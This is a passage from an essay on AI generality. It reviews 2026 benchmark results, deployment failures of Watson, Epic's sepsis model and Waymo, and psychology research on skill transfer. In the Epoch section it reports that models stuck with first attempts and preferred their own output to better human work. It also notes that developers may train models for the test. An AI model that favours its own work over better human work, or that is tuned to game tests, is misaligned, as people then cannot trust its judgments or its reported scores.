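Some of the best tests of breadth use work that people needed done. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

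The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that ordinary benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in a job, partly because the tasks are often easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's staff instead held the models to the standards they would expect of a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

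In a second round with newer models, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

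Epoch's sample is small, and other organisations may judge good work differently. Unlike Deep Blue, a model that averages 82% on graphics, planning and writing has a wide range. But if it doesn't meet the standard on any of them, it lacks some qualities that good work requires in all these jobs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. It puts the rate at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, interprets the gap as a sign of weakness in core software engineering. That may be right, but the second kind of task may also be harder for people, in which case the gap is only weak evidence that the agents are narrow.

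Agents succeed less often at longer tasks, which suggests that difficulty matters. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI measured tasks that its researchers had chosen to hand over, and people presumably hand over more of the work they expect an agent to manage.

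Leading models also differ in what they do best. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch's index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between Deep Blue's ability at chess and its ability in these two subjects, where it could not have scored anything.

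### Failures at easy questions

By Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's standard, a general system should fail only at hard problems, so mistakes on easy ones are especially informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

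The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and measured how often each was right on a single try and how often it was right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try. Their consistency scores averaged 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%.

A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its mistakes were independent. But in every family, each of the five best models could find a right answer when it had several chances, so they had the ability and sometimes failed to use it. Deep Blue, by contrast, would have failed at tic-tac-toe no matter how many tries it had.

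Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on questions with images than on questions in text. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, further reasoning from that number won't correct it. McDermott complained in 1997 that Deep Blue couldn't recognise a chess piece. Today's models can, but vision is still one of their less reliable abilities.

These scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Blüml and colleagues also looked for weak spots when they chose changes to Atari games that most of their agents couldn't handle. The average score over all easy questions would certainly be higher.

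### Games without instructions

General-purpose models have become good at some video games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best ones went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But people have written a lot about the game, so a model may have learned good strategies before it starts playing.

ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of tests that Chollet began, is designed to remove this advantage. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to press buttons, see what changes, work out the goal and reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that things on the screen can be objects, and people can solve all of them. Leading models scored below 1% when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched this one in March 2026.

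Scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for the model with two versions of the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Each cell of the table gives the score and the cost of the test.

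| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%; $48,090 | 98.4%; $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%; $40,705 | 99.9%; $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%; $37,317 | 98.4%; $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%; $26,098 | 98.6%; $17,332 |

When Astra reasoned more, the test was cheaper to run because Astra solved the games in fewer actions. The extra reasoning also raised its score a great deal when it had only its notes, but barely changed the score when it kept its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

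Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the near-perfect score to the test setup. The setup clearly mattered, but it contained no information about the games. A person who had to forget everything except a few notes after each move would also do much worse, and few people would conclude that this person couldn't learn new games.

OpenAI had met the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, so its very low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn was a problem with memory. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the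 official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the more generous harness by December. This result is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar game with its weights fixed. DQN, by contrast, couldn't cross the road in Freeway after the cars had stopped.

The scores don't show how much the model had practiced on similar games. Developers had known the test's format since March and could have made thousands of games like those in it. Chollet's measure of intelligence would divide Astra's achievement by that practice, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it. Faisal also reports that the team Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using a program that can run offline. Competitors build such programs for the contest, so a good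 score doesn't prove that a system can do anything else.

### New mathematics

In 2026 language models proved many theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can do more than repeat what they have read. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists a disproof in May of a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and hundreds of other results that OpenAI released in October.

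The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero. The conjecture is that all of them, apart from some simple exceptions, lie on a single line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Before 2026, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic reported that earlier in 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the full hypothesis but raised this figure to 67.2%.

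On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), they also confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar statement, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of such checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 separate files of code, all of which passed.

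Recall alone can't explain this, since there was no proof to recall. Claude may well have used many known techniques, as human mathematicians do, but it had to combine them in a new way. It didn't work entirely alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Alpöge contributed more at earlier stages. The origins of the Navier–Stokes proof are more disputed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions both the rumours among mathematicians and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

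De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, and that these proofs don't qualify. The Riemann proof is hard to read. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the true figure is about 60,000. Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

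This matters a lot for mathematics, but much less for whether Claude can do more than repeat its training data. The proof is correct, and somebody or something had to find it. McDermott's reply to people who complained that Deep Blue didn't understand chess also applies here. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics.

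A model can prove a new theorem without entering a new domain. A version of AlphaZero trained on chess played moves that nobody had played before, but it could only play chess. Mathematics in Lean resembles chess in that a computer can tell for certain whether an attempt has succeeded. Developers can therefore let a model practise on a huge number of problems and reward it for correct proofs, much as AlphaZero learned from wins and losses. For such a model, an unsolved problem in number theory may be closer to a very difficult chess position than to a different game.

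### Two ways to read an uneven record

Models from the same family can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscount coffee mugs. One explanation is that they are narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but on a larger scale. They do best where developers have plenty of examples or an automatic way to check answers, as in mathematics, and worse where quality is a matter of judgement, as in Epoch's research tasks. Most of the improvement has also come from training new models, rather than from existing models learning to do better. An agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in 2025, and its successors reached 41.3% after a great deal of work by engineers, as with Deep Blue between its two matches.

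The other explanation is that the models are general, but with strengths and weaknesses unlike ours. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to meeting this definition. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition has two large omissions, physical work and dealing with other people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument supports this second explanation too. People are bad at multiplying eight-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator does instantly, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

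Both explanations fit most of the current scores, because both allow for high and low ones. They differ more in what they predict when a fixed model works for a while on a task unlike anything in its training. If the model is merely narrow on a larger scale, it should stay bad at the task until its developers collect examples and retrain it. If it is general, it should improve as it works. The ARC-AGI-3 results favour the second explanation, at least for small, tidy games that respond at once to every action. Epoch's tasks are messier, and on those the models tend to stick with their first attempt and prefer it to better human work, which is closer to what the first explanation predicts.

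## Systems in use that met conditions they were not built for

Researchers testing a system choose how the conditions differ from its training, but nobody controls this once a company puts the system to use. Doctors or passengers may then be the ones who discover a problem. Watson, a sepsis alarm and Waymo's driverless cars all worked well under some conditions and then encountered different ones.

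### Watson, from quiz show to cancer ward

IBM's next famous contest machine after Deep Blue was Watson, which in February 2011 beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson was adapted to short general-knowledge clues, each with one correct answer of a few words. It searched a stored library for possible answers, scored the evidence for each in many ways, and combined the scores using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions. It pressed the buzzer only if its best answer scored high enough.

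IBM then applied Watson to cancer treatment, where little of what had worked for quiz questions applied. A patient's record is a long file full of abbreviations and gaps. Several treatments may be reasonable, and doctors may never learn whether a different one would have worked better. IBM had no equivalent of the thousands of old quiz questions with known answers, so it relied on human judgement. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, taught Watson for Oncology which treatments they preferred, partly by using invented patients.

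In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". For one invented patient, who had lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, had a separate Watson project. Auditors from the University of Texas found that it had cost about $62 million by 2016, and doctors never used the tool in routine care. The hospital had also switched to a new electronic records system that the tool did not work with. The auditors examined contracts and payments and expressly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked, so the $62 million is not proof that Watson failed at medicine, though people often cite it that way.

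Other hospitals compared Watson's advice with their own doctors' decisions. At Manipal Hospitals in India, the two agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, they agreed in only 49% of 656 colon cancer cases. That figure rises to about 66% if it includes the options that Watson listed as worth considering, as the Indian figure does. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after finding agreement of about 33%.

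We would expect low agreement if a system had been trained on the practices of one New York hospital and then used in countries with other guidelines, drugs and insurance rules. But the studies also covered different cancers, and when Watson and a doctor disagreed, the doctor may have been wrong.

In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm. By then IBM was using the Watson name for products that had little in common with the quiz machine. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the quiz machine would have done in a hospital, and better evidence of how much IBM had to rebuild.

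### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Epic makes the patient records software that many American hospitals use. It also supplied those hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

We can measure such a model by how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found 63% across about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alarm setting studied, the model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to examine about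 eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Both the hospital and the method of evaluation had changed, so the model's worse result may not be due to the hospital alone. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic and counted only the model's scores from before sepsis began. A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the timing matters. The model got 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

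The hospital and the model were the same in all three calculations, so distribution shift can't explain the 34-point difference. It more likely arises because doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and the model uses those orders once they are in the record. If so, the model resembles the Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle, and it may have been almost as poor at early warning in the hospitals where Epic developed it. Measuring how much performance fell because of the move would require using the same metric at both the old and the new hospitals.

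*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a cleaner example of a shift, in which the patients changed but the building, software and staff hardly did. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients since February and the model was raising false alarms.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and, according to STAT, recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This shifted part of the work of adapting the model from Epic to each hospital.

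### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities, and its safety record on ordinary streets is very good. By Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance.

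The company has an interest in this figure, but an independent study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS study of 2021–2024 |
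|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two columns count different crashes in different years, and the IIHS data for Austin cover few miles. Both columns show Waymo's cars crashing much less often overall, but they differ on where the advantage is largest, so it would be rash to rank the cities by how well the system suits them.

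Waymo did not begin to offer passengers freeway rides until November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, lists incidents that began the following spring. One car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction.

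The public heard about the problem from a passenger, Elliot Slade, who posted a video on May 19. He wrote that his taxi had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, and that he "thought we were about to die" (SFist, 2026).

Waymo gave two possible causes in the recall report. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Avoiding hazards usually makes a car safer, but it may also lead the car into an empty lane behind a row of cones if the software doesn't give enough weight to why the lane is empty.

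Waymo stopped its freeway rides, changed its software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and began to resume the rides on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that they are returning in stages, starting with Phoenix.

Despite the fix, Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

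California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Route 101 incident happened despite the earlier corrections (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country.

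The state's decision is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so the human drivers in its comparison were on surface streets. The analysis also stops in June, and it counts injuries, so a car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone doesn't add to the total.

An average over hundreds of millions of miles could hide a severe weakness, even one that caused injuries. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a Waymo car meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and has an injury crash in one of every ten such encounters. No regulator would accept that rate. But it would add only one injury crash per million miles, for a total of 1.67, and Waymo could still report 56% fewer than human drivers. Deep Blue's skill at chess was easy to tell apart from its helplessness at everything else. That is harder with Waymo because the weakness is within driving itself,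 and a passenger can encounter it a minute later in the same ride.

### What gets reported

These cases show that conditions do change in real use and that the changes cause problems. A hospital went without its alarms, a taxi company went without freeways, and passengers were frightened. The cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because successes are less likely to be reported. A sepsis model that worked just as well at its twentieth hospital is unlikely to be the subject of an article, and passengers are unlikely to post videos of a taxi staying out of a closed lane. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the 11 autumn incidents without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed without trouble.

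How much gets reported also depends on who is checking, so a system can have a clean record simply because nobody checks it. Waymo must report its defects and crashes to the federal agency, while IIHS points out that people report only about half of their crashes. Epic's model was already in wide use when outside researchers published the Michigan results.

The causes of these failures are even harder to establish. In the laboratory, Blüml and colleagues could freeze one paddle in Pong and leave everything else unchanged. When Watson moved from New York to Korea, the patients, cancers, insurance rules and doctors all changed at once, so their effects are hard to separate. For the construction zones, we have Waymo's explanation, which joins two causes with "and/or" and so leaves open whether one or both were responsible. We also don't know whether the cars failed in November for the same reasons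 as in May.

### Working near the limits

Companies and hospitals rarely know exactly where a system's competence ends, so they combine several precautions.

One response is to state a system's limits in advance. Makers of driverless cars call these limits the *operational design domain*, which covers conditions such as location, road type and weather. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* concerns an enlarged domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, that California's motor vehicle department approved in November 2025. Waymo's cars count as Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning they can do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that Level 5, which would cover all conditions, doesn't exist yet.

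Tightening a system's operating limits is also the quickest repair. When flooded roads led to a recall earlier in 2026, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a lasting remedy, according to NHTSA's notice. In November it similarly stopped driving on freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had no remedy for the closed-lane problem at the time of the recall.

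A system's stated limits can differ from its actual ones, though. Waymo's stated domain included Bay Area freeways, but once a crew put out cones, a car couldn't handle a stretch of road that it could have handled an hour earlier that evening.

A second precaution is to test at each new site. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist in the car, then carries its own employees without one, and then opens the service to the public. It treats the city's freeways as a further step. California's rules from April 2026 similarly require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Fredly (2026), *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

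Fifty thousand miles is enough to find common faults but far too little to measure safety. At the human rate in Waymo's analysis, an average driver would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance. Most human drivers would have none, and so would many self-driving cars that are much worse than a human. Rare conditions, such as a lane that closed an hour ago, may not come up.

Monitoring has to catch problems that the tests missed. A hospital can watch for a jump in the number of alarms, as Michigan did in 2020, or check whether its new patients look different from the old ones. As with the spam filter that moved to a new user, these checks can't show whether the right answers have changed. To learn that, somebody has to find out which patients had sepsis. Waymo has a committee that reviews incidents, and the company restricted freeway driving after the events in Phoenix and again after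 those in the Bay Area.

Repairs also need monitoring because they can fail. Federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after the update. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained the Go program against one kind of ring of stones, it lost to slightly different rings.

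The last resort is to hand over to a person. Watson's advice went to a doctor and Epic's alarms to hospital staff. Waymo's cars can get help from people remotely, and its spring recall expanded this help for cars that enter construction zones. Handing over works best when the system can detect that it is in difficulty. In one *Jeopardy!* round, Watson had to answer even if its confidence was low. It gave Toronto as a doubtful answer under the category "U.S. Cities", but it had bet only $947, so it lost little. A car that mistakes a construction zone for open road doesn't detect a problem that would prompt it to ask for help.

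Someone outside the car may therefore have to tell it what to do. California's rules now let officials send emergency geofencing messages that tell driverless cars to keep out of an area, and the officials can set how long the order lasts, according to the California DMV. An older method is a police officer's raised hand, which every driver is supposed to understand. Waymo's other November recall concerned this kind of signal. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then briefly lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed.

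## How general human intelligence is

A person usually takes over when a machine reaches the limit of its competence, on the assumption that people cope better with unfamiliar conditions. People mostly did cope better on the altered Atari games. But psychologists have tested for more than a century how far skills extend beyond what people have practised, and some of their results look a lot like those for machines.

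### Chess masters and shuffled boards

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters don't consider more moves than weaker players do, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used positions from real games and boards with the pieces shuffled at random.

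The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated the figures in the last row from a graph in the earlier paper.

| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
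| Shuffled middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Nobody can hold 16 separate pieces in short-term memory. Chase and Simon argued that the master remembered *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king with its pawns. If short-term memory holds about five chunks of four or five pieces each, the master can remember 20 pieces or more. Shuffling the pieces breaks up the chunks, so the master has to remember single pieces like everyone else.

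The players' timing fitted this explanation. When they copied a board they could still see, they seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated longer pauses in the memory test as gaps between chunks. Recognising a whole game made little difference to the master's recall. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions, and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the others.

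Psychologists usually estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Each chunk seems to be tied to particular squares, because players remember less when an experimenter mirrors the board, even though the pieces still attack and defend each other the same way.

Chase and Simon's experiment with shuffled boards tested three people, and its result became a textbook example of expertise vanishing outside its domain. Gobet and Simon collected 13 such experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more of the shuffled boards than the weakest group. If skill made no difference, that would happen about once in 600 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, in which the master did worst.

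The advantage on random boards was small. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about five more pieces on a real board and only one more on a random board. Gobet and Simon think that a random board sometimes contains a familiar chunk by accident, and that masters notice more of these because they know more chunks. Their computer model of chess memory also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more chunks from real games. When Gobet and Simon revisited the original 1973 experiment in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they again found evidence of chunks, and their masters' chunks were larger than the original master's.

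In this memory test, masters lose roughly four fifths of their advantage when the position doesn't resemble one from a real game. They may keep more of it when choosing a move, because they can still look ahead.

### How far practice spreads

Some teachers have recommended Latin to improve logical thinking in other subjects. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested this kind of idea by training people in one small skill and measuring their progress in similar ones. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, with word-marking tests before and after the training.

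In another experiment from the same series, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they were much more accurate. They also improved on other shapes, but nearly all of them improved less than on rectangles like the ones they had practised with. Skill at guessing one size did not reliably extend to the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that difference could be luck, but four of the six sets of guesses the researchers checked had too many such jumps for luck to explain.

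Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share *identical elements*. For example, someone who learns that they always underestimate areas can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles.

Psychologists now distinguish *near transfer*, as when someone who can use a Samsung phone learns to use an iPhone, from *far transfer* between loosely related subjects such as mathematics and Latin. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined studies in which children took lessons in chess or music, or practised tasks that exercise *working memory*, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The children were then tested on other abilities, such as reading, mathematics and general intelligence.

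The table gives the trained children's advantage over a control group in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.34 would put the average trained child ahead of about 63% of untrained children, and an advantage of 0.03 ahead of about 51%. A *passive* control group does no new activity, while an *active* one does a different new activity, which should produce similar excitement and expectations of improvement.

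| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Most of the apparent benefit disappears when the children in the control group also do something new. But children who had practised working memory still did better than an active control group on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations, which is evidence of near transfer.

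In a larger analysis, Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 people. The far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The estimate for chess rests on only three samples, but the overall pattern is consistent, and individual claims of success have not held up well. For example, an influential experiment reported that people who trained on a working memory task improved on a test of general reasoning, but *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports that training on the same type of task produced no such improvement.

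Music is the most disputed case. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's (2020) data and objected to some of the comparisons. In several studies, the control group practised the sounds of language and was then tested on them. Those children needed only near transfer, while the music pupils needed far transfer, so a tie was quite a good result for music. After removing 21 such comparisons, Bigand and Tillmann found an average benefit of 0.23.

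That correction is reasonable, although it came after the results were known. Lu, Shi and Musib (2025), in *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children*, found average benefits of 0.38 for self-control and 0.35 for working memory across ten studies of children aged three to six. Averages of that size have shrunk before when researchers required active control groups. Music lessons may have a small effect on unrelated skills, but teaching those skills directly has a much larger one.

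In one trial, adults over 65 spent five to six weeks practising how to find things quickly on a computer screen, with follow-up sessions one to three years later. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026), they were less likely than an untrained control group to be diagnosed with dementia over the next two decades. UF Health's *decades later brain training lowers dementia risk* puts the reduction at a quarter. Gobet and Sala criticise other studies for using untrained control groups, though a placebo effect seems unlikely to last 20 years. Even if the training did protect the brain, that would not show that the skill carried over to new tasks.

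### Vowels, beer and cheats

Thorndike and Woodworth compared slightly different tasks, whereas a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s lets researchers keep the logic the same and change only the story. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule.

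The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* recounts that only five of the first 128 students who tried the puzzle got it right. Nearly half chose A and 4, and a third chose only A. In later studies, about 10% of people typically solved it, according to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*.

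Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar. Each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, cola, 22 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the A and 7 cards.

In 1971, Wason and a colleague reported that everyday stories made the puzzle easier, but according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that some familiar stories didn't help their students, although about three quarters of the students solved the drinking version.

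Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that evolution had given people special procedures for reasoning about exchanges, in which anyone who takes a benefit must meet a condition. These would make people good at spotting cheats, even in stories about unfamiliar customs. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) compare the procedures to a key that fits one kind of lock. If they are right, evolution specialised part of human reasoning for exchanges, much as engineers wired Deep Blue for the moves of chess pieces.

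The basic finding holds up. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) describes four experiments with 760 people. The first reproduced the advantage for stories about exchange. Cosmides's explanation is less secure. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) note that people also often do well with rules about physical danger, where nobody is cheating. Her theory would need a separate procedure for those rules.

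Critics also doubt that the versions pose the same problem. *A cheater-detection module?* points out that people given the vowel rule must decide whether it describes the cards correctly, while people given the drinking rule must find who might be disobeying it. People may do better on the drinking version simply because they are told to look for violations. Some critics argue that the card puzzle can't test Cosmides's theory at all.

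On either explanation, people who would catch an underage drinker fail to see that the version with vowels and numbers requires the same check. Their ability to find exceptions to a rule depends heavily on how the rule is described. This form of brittleness affects even university students solving a puzzle with only four cards.

### Narrow skills and wide learning

Most of these experiments measure how useful a skill is outside the domain where a person learned it. They provide little evidence about how many skills a person can learn, so they don't show that people are narrow systems too.

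Suppose a chess master and someone who has never played chess both need 40 hours of lessons to learn to drive. Chess saved the master no time, so the transfer from chess to driving is zero, but both can now drive. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that they had tested whether training in one task made people better at another, but not whether it helped them improve faster once they started to practise the other task.

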